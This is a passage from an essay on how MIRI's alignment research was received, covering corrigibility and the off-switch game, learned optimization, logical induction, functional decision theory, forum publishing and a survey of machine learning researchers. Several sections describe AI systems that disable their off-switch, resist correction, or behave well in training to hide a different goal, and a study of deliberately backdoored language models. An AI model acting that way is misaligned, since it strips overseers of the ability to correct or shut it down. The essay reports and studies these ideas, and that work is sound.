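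Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made the same point about programming errors. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider Berkeley framework in which a machine learns a person's goals.) Carey, then an assistant research fellow at MIRI, constructed cases in which a mistake in the range of goals the robot considers possible removes its incentive to obey, and noted the parallel with the difficulties in the 2015 paper. MIRI also raised a related objection, which it called "fully updated deference". Once a machine has learned all it can about human preferences from watching people, it has no further reason to defer to them. The blogger Scott Alexander explained the objection for a wider audience in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) and admitted that he had struggled for a very long time to understand MIRI's article. His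 difficulty is a small piece of evidence for the isolation explanation, because he comes from the rationalist community and was better placed than most readers to follow the article.

"The Off-Switch Game" also restates only part of the problem set out in the 2015 paper "Corrigibility". The game has one robot and one decision, and it leaves out deception, broken safety measures and the building of successors, which make up most of the 2015 paper's requirements.

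Other researchers have used both versions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recast the model as a standard game of incomplete information, in which nature first draws the action's value and only the human sees it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) let the human first send the robot evidence about their preferences. It proves that a robot without uncertainty will disable the switch if the human's rationality is limited. Nayebi (2026), a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to the original criteria and restated all five in a paper for an AAAI workshop on machine ethics. Holtman considers the criteria the 2015 paper's main historical contribution, but considers its attempt to design an agent that meets them a failure. According to *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), researchers have made little progress in defining goals that are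 both useful and corrigible since Soares and colleagues set the criteria.

AI companies now face this problem in practice. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to generally put safety first when Claude's aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development, and Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is closer to the 2015 paper than to the Berkeley game. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that in some sense understands that it may be flawed, and said that nobody was close to being able to formalize one. Anthropic does not formalize it either, but explains the aim in ordinary language and uses the text in training. The resemblance is close, although a company that trains fallible systems could have arrived at the same aim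 without reading MIRI's work.

### Learned optimization

Training a neural network means searching for settings that score well on a measure called the loss function. The trained network may itself search, for instance by comparing plans and choosing the one that best meets some goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) coined the term *mesa-optimization* for this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked when training produces such a network and what goal it will have.

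The goal a network learns may not match the loss function. If a company trains a network to reach the exits of mazes, and every exit in training is a green door, the network might learn to plan routes to exits or to green doors. Both goals score perfectly in training, and the difference appears only in a maze with, for example, a gray exit and a green cupboard. There, a capable planner that had learned to seek green doors would go efficiently to the cupboard. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about a network that understands it is in training and behaves well so that nobody changes its goal. The corrigibility paper had described the same resistance to correction, but in this case training produces it without any programmer writing down a faulty goal.

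The paper's five authors included Scott Garrabrant of MIRI and Evan Hubinger, who had been an intern at OpenAI, where he worked on theoretical safety research with Paul Christiano. Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI by the time AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, interviewed him about the paper. He and his colleagues released it as a preprint and on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They thanked Christiano and Jan Leike, among others, for comments. Both then worked on safety at large AI companies, so the idea had readers there from the start. Most of these early readers were already part of the small AI safety community.

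The idea later spread in two forms. Hubinger took one of them to Anthropic. In a January 2024 study, he and his colleagues deliberately trained language models to behave well until a certain trigger appeared, and found that standard safety training often failed to remove the hidden behavior. The study did not test whether such deception arises by itself. The other form is more modest. *Corrigibility Transformation*, citing 2022 work by Shah and others, argues for keeping AI correctable partly because a system may generalize wrongly from its training even when its goal was specified correctly. This keeps the concern about learning the wrong goal but drops the claim that the network contains a search process, which is hard to check. A literature search for "mesa-optimization" would miss research of this kind, which may or may not owe anything to the 2019 paper.

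### Logical induction

The third idea, logical induction, persuaded Open Philanthropy's enthusiastic reviewer in 2017. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) described an algorithm that gives a probability to every statement in a formal mathematical language and improves these probabilities over time. All five authors were at MIRI.

"Logical Induction" defines good reasoning by analogy with a market. Each statement is a share that pays \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability is the price at which it will buy or sell. The central requirement, roughly, is that no trader who uses a reasonably fast method and risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits. Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of π is a 7" at 12 cents for one distant digit after another. If 7s turn up about a tenth of the time, a trader who sells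 one share on each digit makes an average of 2 cents a share, for a total of \$20 after 1,000 digits, and the total grows without limit. A reasoner that meets the requirement therefore has to bring its price toward 10 cents long before it can calculate the digits.

"Logical Induction" derives many properties from this one requirement. The algorithm learns patterns among mathematical statements before it can prove them, and it learns to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradoxes of self-reference. Its probabilities become fully consistent with logic only in the limit. The result answers an old question in the philosophy of probability by building on what economists and philosophers have long argued, that a rational person's bets should not allow someone else to make a sure profit.

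Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) published a short version of their work on logical induction, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, in a peer-reviewed computer science series, and the University of Cambridge hosted a talk on the work (*Logical Induction*). But the response has been small for such a general result. Longterm Wiki's entry *Logical Inductors*, which includes a copy of the paper retrieved in March 2026, lists 39 citations for it, about four a year, and marks one of them as influential.

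Such counts deserve some caution. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled a catalog of safety research with citation counts in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper. Their own analysis left out forum posts and everything from before 2016. A count with these exclusions would miss the corrigibility paper and much of the discussion of learned optimization. Follow-up work by researchers outside MIRI matters more for this comparison. Several of them, including Hadfield-Menell and Nayebi, did further work on the shutdown problem, but little comparable outside work on logical induction is on record.

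### Functional decision theory and the philosophers

Functional decision theory is about how to choose when other people can predict the choice. Philosophers have mostly argued over two theories. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed a third, under which an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best result. This matters because the same function may be running elsewhere, for example in the mind of someone predicting the agent.

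A standard test of decision theories uses two transparent boxes. One holds \$1,000. The other holds \$1 million if a predictor expected the agent to leave the \$1,000 behind on seeing the million, and otherwise it is empty. Someone who sees the million would gain \$1,000 by taking both boxes, but people who reason that way usually find the second box empty. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, those who would leave the \$1,000 behind average about \$990,000, and those who always take both average \$11,000. Functional decision theory recommends leaving the \$1,000.

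Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic philosopher who had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal that rejected it, thinks that this confuses two questions. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he argues that taking both boxes is rational, since it guarantees \$1,000 more than the alternative. In his view, the predictor pays people for being irrational, so it is no surprise that they end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a way of deciding by how well it serves the agent, so they can answer that the \$1,000 is guaranteed only once the contents of the boxes are fixed, and the contents depend on how the agent decides. Schwarz can accept that it would be good to be the sort of person who leaves the money and still deny that leaving it is rational.

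William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found effective altruism, used a more dramatic case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent has to take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs \$100 to take. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if they expected the agent to go right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion times, and the agent can see a bomb on the left. Functional decision theory says to go left and burn to death. An agent that always goes left almost never meets a bomb and saves \$100 nearly every time, so paying would make sense only for someone who valued their life at more than

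$$\frac{\$100}{10^{-24}} = \$10^{26}$$

MacAskill considers the recommendation plainly wrong, because the agent can see the bomb. A defender has to say that one should judge the policy across all cases, including those without a bomb, and that the example feels compelling because it starts from an event that almost never happens. They disagree about what a theory of rational choice should evaluate, and more examples are unlikely to settle it. MacAskill also objected that there may be no fact about which other things in the world are running the agent's function, because whether two physical systems compute the same function can depend on how an observer reads their symbols. This objection is harder to answer by appealing to the whole policy.

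In 2020 a leading philosophy journal, *The Journal of Philosophy*, published a case for functional decision theory, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which Soares had written with Ben Levinstein, an academic decision theorist. The first version, which MIRI (2017) announced, had appeared at least three years earlier. The paper applies the theory to a series of decision problems and reports that the theory gains more utility than its rivals in every one. Publication shows that referees found the argument worth discussing, but MacAskill reported that academic decision theorists in general did not take the theory seriously, while many rationalists did.

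He also noted that decision theorists had said very little about the theory in public, so the isolation explanation could still hold for most of them. It does not hold for MacAskill himself or for Schwarz, who both read the theory closely and explained what they thought was wrong with it. MacAskill also had no obvious reason to distrust MIRI, since his own movement overlaps with its supporters. These two critiques weaken Dewey's view that social barriers explain philosophers' neglect of this work.

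### What could explain the differences

| Idea | First public form | Main terms | Best-documented use by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | Workshop paper, announced 2014 | Expected utility | New models at Berkeley and elsewhere; criteria still in use in 2026 |
| Learned optimization | Preprint and forum posts, 2019 | Machine learning, with coined words | Experiments on language models |
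| Logical induction | Preprint, 2016 | Logic, computability, markets | Few citations; one influential favorable review |
| Functional decision theory | Preprints, 2017 | Decision theory | One leading journal article; detailed criticism |

Venue explains little of this pattern. Functional decision theory reached the most prestigious journal of the four but persuaded few academics, while learned optimization spread from a preprint and two forums. Forum publication still limits who sees a text, but the readers who mattered here were on the forums. Academic co-authors seem to have helped with publication. A journal accepted the paper written with Levinstein, while Schwarz and his editors rejected the one by Yudkowsky and Soares alone. However, the two papers also differed in content, and neither changed many minds.

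Wording is a more plausible explanation for why researchers took up some ideas and not others. The shutdown problem was already in standard notation, so the Berkeley researchers could turn it into a game without first learning MIRI's other concepts. But wording doesn't explain every case, since logical induction also uses familiar ideas from betting and markets, and "mesa-optimization" is an odd term from MIRI's circle. Fit with deep learning explains why researchers took up learned optimization, which is about trained networks by definition. It explains less about corrigibility, because neither the 2015 paper nor the off-switch game depends on how the machine is built.

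The remaining explanation is that researchers may have taken up the ideas they could use in their own work. The corrigibility paper described an unsolved problem that other researchers could state in a page and try to solve with tools they already had. A doctoral student can propose a new agent and check it against five criteria. Logical induction was a finished solution to a problem that most AI researchers had not felt a need to solve. By the 2020s, companies also had systems that they wanted to be able to correct, which gave them a practical reason to be interested in corrigibility and learned optimization. This fits the merit explanation, if merit includes being useful to other researchers. But several explanations will fit only four ideas, and the most successful idea was both useful and easy to restate, so either quality could account for its success.

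MIRI's choice of topics made it likely that other researchers would neglect some of its work. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wrote that they looked for "uncrowded" problems. They left out program verification, which they thought crucial for highly reliable software, because an active community was already working on it. Choosing uncrowded problems is a sensible way for a small group to add something new, but a topic that nobody else studies has no existing readership. The HOL paper, the 2016 reviewers' favorite, used tools from a similarly active research community.

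### The case for agent foundations, and where its researchers went

Supporters of the program never expected it to work mainly through citations. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found four arguments for it that supporters and critics had often conflated.

The weakest of the four arguments for this research requires only that it teach something relevant to safety, for example how a flawed decision procedure might make an AI fail. The second is that researchers must clear up their confusion about minds and agents before they can align anything. Yudkowsky compared the situation to planning a Moon rocket before anyone had invented calculus. On this view, the research can succeed without producing a finished theory. The third argument is more ambitious. It holds that a sufficiently exact theory of rationality would let people build at least one advanced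 AI that they understood from the ground up. The fourth is far harder to satisfy, because it requires a theory that can predict how any AI will behave, including a neural network whose workings nobody can read.

The four ideas support the weakest argument well. Corrigibility and learned optimization gave people names for failures that they now test for. These two ideas also give the second argument some support, since they made a vague worry more definite. There is almost no support for the third or the fourth, because no company has built an advanced AI from MIRI's theory and nobody can use the theory to predict what a large neural network will do. Corrigibility is also weak evidence for the program, because the 2014 agenda listed it under error-tolerant design, separately from highly reliable agent design, the program's core. Logical induction and functional decision theory belong most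 clearly to that core, and outsiders have used them least. Rice and Manheim concluded that no academic discipline had embraced the research or fully evaluated it. They linked this partly to its aims, which cut across several fields.

Soares and Fallenstein used the history of computer chess to argue for patience. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Claude Shannon's 1950 account of searching a tree of possible moves made it seem obvious that a machine could, although the method was far too slow to use. Agent foundations was meant to do the same for intelligence in general. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that practice has often come before theory, and claimed only that some insights had to come first where mistakes could kill people. AI companies have since built very capable systems without those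 insights. Critics can take this as proof that the theory was unnecessary, while supporters can see it as the dangerous case in which practice has come first. The systems' capability cannot settle the disagreement, because the argument was about whether people could make such systems safe.

MIRI began keeping its research private by default, out of concern that publication could speed up progress toward superintelligence, and this left outsiders little to evaluate. A large research push in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing, and MIRI then turned to warning the public and governments. Its researchers also dispersed. Jessica Taylor, who worked on both logical induction and the paper on delays, had left in 2017, and Hubinger moved to Anthropic. Some people whom MIRI once supported still pursue the mathematics in their own research programs, but they now have to recruit for a subject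 that its best-known sponsor has largely abandoned. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a year learning it might reasonably hesitate for that reason, even before forming an opinion of the theorems.

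## How LessWrong's venues and vocabulary affect who reads the work

The idea of learned optimization could spread from a preprint and two forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, because people at the large AI companies already read the forums. Many other researchers don't, and some alignment research appears nowhere else. How the forums work affects who finds that research, and the vocabulary its writers use affects whether newcomers can follow it.

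### Who may post, and who judges the work

Anyone can open an account on LessWrong and publish research there. Moderators check new users' first contributions and limit how often they can post. Readers then judge the work by voting on it and arguing about it in the comments.

The LessWrong team launched the Alignment Forum, which is more selective than LessWrong, in 2018. Three years later, the forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* put the full membership at 50 to 100 people. Members can post without review and can also promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Anyone else has to submit a post, which appears on LessWrong immediately while the forum decides whether to accept it. The forum promises a decision within three days, and at least one sentence of explanation if it rejects the post.

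At a scientific journal, an editor picks referees who know the subject, and they read the whole paper before the editor accepts or rejects it. On a forum, readers choose what to read. A post that interests many people may get closer scrutiny than a journal would give it, while a technical post on an unpopular subject may get none. *An Alignment Journal*, an April 2026 plan for a new journal, says that informally published work often lacks deep expert review, except for the most popular work.

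Machine learning researchers also rely heavily on arXiv, a server where they can post papers before peer review or without it. Its moderators reject some submissions, though they don't act as referees. They rejected one researcher's analysis of how neural networks learn for being a blog post, although one moderator apparently liked the content. They rejected it again after the author had it typeset as a paper.

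The Alignment Forum deliberately closed its membership. One of the site's administrators defended this in a reply to *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student's complaint. Nearly all the researchers the team had consulted beforehand said they would not take part in an open forum, because most open forums were so poor. Members also decide what other people see, so the team invited only people with long records of work it considered good.

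The student worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and so had expertise that alignment researchers needed. The student said they applied to join the forum twice in 2020 and got no reply. A co-author who was already a member then posted their joint review of interpretability research from his own account. The student was listed on the post but could not answer comments there. The administrator apologized and explained that the commenting problem was a bug, and that the team treated applications as information for later rounds of invitations. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference and discuss it with researchers there, although the forum's supporters usually describe academia as the institution that is hard to get into. This is one person's experience, and in August 2021 the forum made it easier for non-members to submit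 work.

### Speed, discussion and reputation

Supporters of the forums value their speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, said that someone who expects AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. People who expect very little time have less reason to publish where outsiders look, so their outlook can influence who reads the research. But a preprint can appear almost as quickly as a forum post, so the need for speed is a good reason to avoid waiting for a journal but a weaker reason not to write a paper at all.

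The quality of discussion is probably a better argument for the forums. One alignment researcher who writes about neuroscience on LessWrong sometimes reads a peer-reviewed paper closely and contacts its author. Some have replied that this researcher may be the first person to read the paper in detail, apart from close collaborators and the referees. Peer review in machine learning also has serious problems. Transformer reported that overworked reviewers increasingly have ChatGPT do their reviews, and that ICML, a major conference, had condemned the practice.

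A forum post is worth less to its author outside the community, however, because universities and government funders don't recognize LessWrong votes as a credential. One LessWrong user showed articles from the site to people working in machine learning. Some had never heard of the author and assumed that journals had good reasons for rejecting the work. Others said it had too little connection to code or mathematics for them to judge whether it was even wrong. That complaint could be a fair criticism of the work or a failure to understand it.

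LessWrong's other content can also put readers off. It hosts posts about rationality and transhumanism, and some that Transformer describes as "techno-eugenics". The doctoral student did not want the interpretability review to appear only there, because academic readers would think of LessWrong as a site about rationality. The student also worried about political associations, since LessWrong prominently featured essays by Scott Alexander, who had become controversial after coverage in the *New York Times*. The administrator called this a valid concern. The team had discussed it when starting the forum and accepted the drawback, partly because earlier alignment forums had usually failed to attract enough regular visitors. Many of the researchers the team wanted were already on LessWrong.

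David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, thought LessWrong's bad reputation came partly from its arguments. He thought the site had endorsed claims that depended on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents", and that machine learning researchers concluded its users were confident beginners. If he is right, those researchers had understood enough to find a real fault, which fits the merit explanation. They may then have ignored better work from the same site because of what they had read before, which would be isolation.

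### Krueger's account of why researchers avoided papers

In *Publish or perish*, Krueger (2023) described a few conversations from the previous year with safety researchers who worked outside universities and the large AI companies. He had urged them to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. They answered that this took a lot of effort and that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to. Krueger replied that they might be missing people with useful expertise whom they had never met. They agreed but said they didn't know how to write such papers. When he suggested learning or hiring help, they said that they were too busy and that nobody wanted to do it.

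Krueger concluded that the problem was incentives, and that funders should perhaps make their money conditional on work that outsiders could read. He also suggested, more cynically, that researchers who don't publish have a "moat" around their subject, because newcomers have to come to them and more skilled competitors are less likely to arrive and make their work obsolete. He added that he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

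Several LessWrong users thought the moat theory was wrong. Forum posts are free to read, so nobody has to approach the author first. Posting an idea without formally publishing it also makes it easier for an academic to take the idea and get the credit, which helps competitors rather than keeping them out. One critic proposed two simpler explanations, that papers weren't worth the time or that researchers exaggerated the effort because formatting and peer review are boring. We can't tell which is right from Krueger's conversations, since he condensed them and didn't say how many people he had spoken to. They are still useful evidence about motives, because a researcher trying to look good would hardly say "everyone I want to talk to already works with me."

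The researcher who wrote about neuroscience defended forum writing most persistently. He argued that getting results into a conference would cut some people's real research by half or more, especially if it changed which problems they chose. He compared them to climate scientists, who he said should spend most of their time working on climate models with other climate scientists, in their own jargon. Good ideas would reach machine learning anyway, he argued, through university researchers who already spoke to both groups. He had reached many neuroscientists himself by writing posts for them and emailing them.

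His opponents answered that most people are not so energetic. They also thought he should count the time that papers save other people. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that a paper takes its author 100 hours and saves 20 outsiders 10 hours each, because they can build on the result instead of working it out again. The field gains 100 hours overall but the author gains none, so an author who considers only their own output will write too few papers. This argument depends on outsiders wanting the result. If only five of them use it, the field loses 50 hours overall.

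Issa Rice guessed that he had spent less than 20 hours writing the forum post that became his paper with David Manheim on the arguments for agent foundations, not counting most of the reading and thinking behind it. Turning the post into a paper took him another 89 hours, by his own log, and took Manheim perhaps 20 to 60. A good part of that time went into new text, figures and citations that improved the work, but some went into making the tone scholarly and struggling with the typesetting software, which did not improve it.

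Turning a post into a paper makes the research easier to find and cite, but the benefit varied a great deal. Manheim had earlier turned a post by Scott Garrabrant into a paper on Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The extra work took about 100 hours. Other authors cited the paper 7 times in its first year and about 50 times after that. When Manheim made the comparison, Google had not yet indexed any citations of the agent foundations paper, which had come out only the year before. The Goodhart paper had had longer to collect citations, but he also thought the agent foundations paper got less attention because it was less technical.

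### When outside work enters the community

Research from outside LessWrong also has to reach its readers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the lead author of "The Off-Switch Game", was frustrated by LessWrong's response to CIRL, the wider framework behind that paper. *Arguing about LessWrong's engagement*, a LessWrong post, collects his Twitter dispute with Oliver Habryka, who runs the site.

Hadfield-Menell meant CIRL as a precise language for describing a class of alignment problems that researchers could probably solve. He said that people from LessWrong mistook it for a proposed solution, then spent more time attacking their misreading than trying to understand the idea. He guessed that at least four in five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with the site would have a similar experience. He also described an economist who published a paper on alignment and posted about it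 on LessWrong. The economist had worked out what would follow from certain assumptions, but commenters disputed only the assumptions, and as far as Hadfield-Menell knew, the economist never worked on alignment again. Hadfield-Menell would not identify him, so nobody could check the story.

Habryka found it absurd to say that LessWrong had dismissed CIRL. The site had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments on it, and he had spent over 50 hours on it himself. He said that critics were responding to Stuart Russell, the better-known co-author, who had publicly promoted CIRL as a new framework for building AI. Hadfield-Menell, who had never posted a correction on LessWrong, answered that he had explained the idea in person to many people from the community and saw little reason to post on a site where academics got hostile replies.

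Lawrence Chan, who had worked in Russell's group at Berkeley, supported parts of both accounts. Hadfield-Menell had explained the intended meaning to him several times, starting in about 2017, and Chan regretted never writing it up. He thought the Berkeley group had not tried very hard to communicate, and that MIRI's relatively uncharitable treatment of the papers had made matters worse. Rohin Shah, another researcher from the group, had explained on the forum that CIRL was not a blueprint for a safe AI, though Chan took the need for this explanation as a sign that the misunderstanding was common.

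CIRL was one of the most discussed ideas to enter the community from outside, yet its lead author believed that few of the people discussing it had understood its purpose. A hundred posts show that the community had been exposed to the idea, but not that readers understood it or that their criticisms were wrong.

Many newcomers to AI safety study mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the particular computations inside a neural network. Researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, had analyzed language models for years before this became popular. According to Transformer, some of these researchers were frustrated that the newcomers did not "meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so tended to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. LessWrong users have made similar complaints about other subjects. One complained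 about a discussion that applied the mathematics of complex systems to language models as though nobody had tried this before.

This isolation wastes the newcomers' time and can make outsiders less willing to read their later work. It is unclear how often this happens, because the people complaining are often those whose work the newcomers failed to cite, and they give no count of rediscovered methods. The habit may not be specific to AI safety, since machine learning researchers in general have a reputation for neglecting earlier work.

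Some NLP researchers have nevertheless taken up mechanistic interpretability, partly for its merit and partly because the field has students and funding. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in a 2024 paper that students need advisors and funders need grant recipients, adding, "There is free pizza." A community with enough students and money can draw outsiders into its subject even while they object to how its members treat earlier research.

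### A journal between the two groups

Some researchers are trying to combine the forums' speed with the credentials of academic publishing. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Journal*, announced on October 22 that their new journal was open for submissions. It pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the review with every accepted paper. The summary is meant to cover the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who should read it. Outsiders normally learn only that a journal accepted a paper, so the summaries could help them judge research in an unfamiliar field.

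The April plan proposed paying $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with bonuses for speed and for writing the summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, two weeks early and with a summary, would earn

$$2 \times (100 + 20 \times 20) + 2 \times 100 + 300 = \$1{,}500$$

The founders conceded that paying reviewers might look odd to other academics, or like another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money. But they thought it might persuade skeptical experts that reviewing for an unknown journal was worth their time.

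The Alignment Journal's senior editors include Hadfield-Menell and Kosoy, whose draft on optimal predictors divided Open Philanthropy's reviewers in 2016. It is too early to tell whether the journal will bring in new readers. Even if its papers get more citations than forum posts, the venue may not be the cause, because the editors will have selected the better work and reviewers will have improved it. A fairer test would compare papers the journal narrowly accepted with papers it narrowly rejected.

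### What specialist words cost

Changing the venue will not help readers who cannot follow the vocabulary. Martínez and Mammola (2021) examined more than 21,000 papers on caves, a subject that attracts scientists from many disciplines, and found that papers with a larger share of specialist words in the title and abstract tended to get fewer citations. Chance is an unlikely explanation in a sample this large, but the study did not randomly assign wording to papers, and those with more specialist words may have had narrower topics that fewer people would need to cite, however clear the writing. Cave researchers also mostly share the same journals, while a reader of alignment research may face an unfamiliar venue as well as unfamiliar words.

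The most direct evidence from AI is Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 people with machine learning experience, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and estimated that 10% responded. Most of those he contacted had written papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 professional contacts and the safety researchers on the Cambridge fellowship program where he did the study.

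Respondents rated how well they knew the term *alignment problem* and three others from AI safety. *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. *Instrumental convergence* is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. *Coherent extrapolated volition*, an idea of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, is what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed and had more time to think.

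| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or know well |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

(The outer columns are from Field, and the middle column is the remainder.) At least 37% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, since 21% knew it fairly well or better and another 16% knew a little. The true figure is higher if anyone chose the answer "heard of it". The paper's abstract mistakenly reports that only 21% had heard of the concept.

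Many respondents were also unfamiliar with terms from machine learning itself. Empirical risk minimization is a basic idea in learning theory, but 43% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. For Markov random fields, a type of statistical model, the figure was 41%. Safety terms used outside the rationalist community can be obscure too. Scalable oversight was a topic in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by mainstream machine learning researchers, but it was only slightly better known than instrumental convergence. The response rate was low, and respondents were probably better informed than the field as a whole, since people interested in safety had more reason to answer.

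Field found that people who knew the terms were more worried. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Squaring this gives about 0.05, so familiarity could account for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

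A few safety researchers may have contributed much of the pattern. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten of the 111. But his four percentages for respondents' careers match whole numbers of people only if about 86 answered that question, and then there were eight. On average the safety researchers disagreed strongly that an AI can always be turned off. Suppose that 25 respondents knew scalable oversight well and four of them agreed with the statement. If eight of the 25 were safety researchers and none of those eight agreed, the share among the other 17 would be

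$$\frac{4}{17} \approx 24\%$$

The gap between this group and the less familiar respondents would fall from 26 percentage points to 17, and the remaining gap would depend on four people's answers.

It is also unclear whether unfamiliarity with AI safety research causes low concern or results from it. Field suggested, in line with the isolation explanation, that skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. But low concern could instead cause the unfamiliarity, because someone who thinks advanced AI is far away or easy to switch off has little reason to learn the vocabulary of people who worry about it. Friends and colleagues could also influence both, since a person who works among safety researchers may pick up their vocabulary and their concerns.

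People can also hold an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, and 63% had at most heard of the term. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% were in both groups. Counting who knows the vocabulary therefore underestimates how far the ideas have spread, though some of these people may have got them from films or worked them out for themselves.

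Field also ran a randomized test, which could in principle separate cause from effect. Each respondent read one of four short texts and rated nine statements about AI before and after. In three of the texts, Stuart Russell summarized the alignment problem, Bill Joy warned about several new technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner described a dramatic near future. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a *Wired* news article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

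Field saw this as a sign that people hold stable worldviews which a short text cannot easily change. The sample was too small to establish that. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale (an assumed figure), the standard error of the difference between two groups would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{22} + \frac{1}{22}} \approx 0.3$$

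To give a clear result, a text would have had to move opinions by about 0.6 points more than the baseline, which is a large shift for five minutes' reading. The test also did not measure whether anyone had learned the unfamiliar terms. A better test of the isolation explanation would give one group of machine learning researchers an alignment result in LessWrong's vocabulary, give another group the same result in their own vocabulary, and see which group could use it.

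Earlier interviews suggest that such a test might find a difference. Vael Gates spoke with about 100 AI experts around March 2022. According to Field, machine learning researchers preferred texts that other machine learning researchers had written for them, and liked technical material better than philosophical material. But a preference for technical texts is partly about content, so changing a paper's wording alone might not win these readers over.

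## How a suffering-focused group negotiated its public language with other longtermists

Wording can also cause distrust between people who share a vocabulary and read the same forums. *Longtermists* think improving the long-term future is among the most important things anyone can do, and many work to prevent human extinction. In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), the Swiss charity that then ran the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), worked with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy on two sets of guidelines, one for writers with suffering-focused views and one for other longtermists. That year Open Philanthropy also recommended a $1 million grant to EAF.

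### Why pessimism about the future causes distrust

People who work to prevent extinction usually assume that a long future would be good. Someone who gives suffering priority may not. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the future will contain 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and that a person counts each unit of suffering $w$ times as heavily as a unit of happiness. The value of the future to that person is

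$$V = 100 - 5w$$

With equal weights, the future is worth 95. When $w$ exceeds 20, the future's value is negative and an empty universe would be better. Two people can therefore agree on every forecast but disagree about whether extinction would be a catastrophe.

Hardly anyone who reaches the darker conclusion wants to act on it. They may care about other people's rights and values, or expect any attempt to fail and make things worse. The conclusion still alarms colleagues who work to prevent extinction. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote in 2013 that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian, for whom reducing suffering is the only aim, would support destroying the world, even by violent means. CLR's staff hold a milder view, but a reader who knows only the label may not notice the difference.

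### What EAF asked of its own side

In *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried about readers who think the future will probably contain more bad than good, think they should maximize expected value by their own lights whatever common sense or other people say, and take ideas seriously enough to act on them in unconventional ways. EAF already argued against that kind of maximizing, and it did not want to discourage taking ideas seriously in general, because it considered this a core idea of effective altruism. So it decided to do less to spread the pessimistic view of the future.

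Promoting pessimism about the future less could mostly reduce the number of harmless pessimists. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that 1,000 of 10,000 readers become pessimists and 1% of those also hold the other two beliefs, which makes ten people to worry about. If writers promoted pessimism half as successfully, there would be five fewer such people, but also 495 fewer pessimists who were never a danger to anyone. Whether the reduced risk is worth that loss depends on how much harm one person could do and on whether the pessimists were right.

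Vollmer and colleagues gave writers four main pieces of advice:

1. Make it unlikely that a reader comes away thinking about causing extinction, preferably by discussing practical ways to reduce s-risks without saying how bad the future could be overall.
2. Present suffering-focused views in a balanced way, with some of the best arguments against them.
3. Promote cooperation and compromise between people with different values.
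4. Use vivid descriptions of suffering only where the main point needs them, and put them in context.

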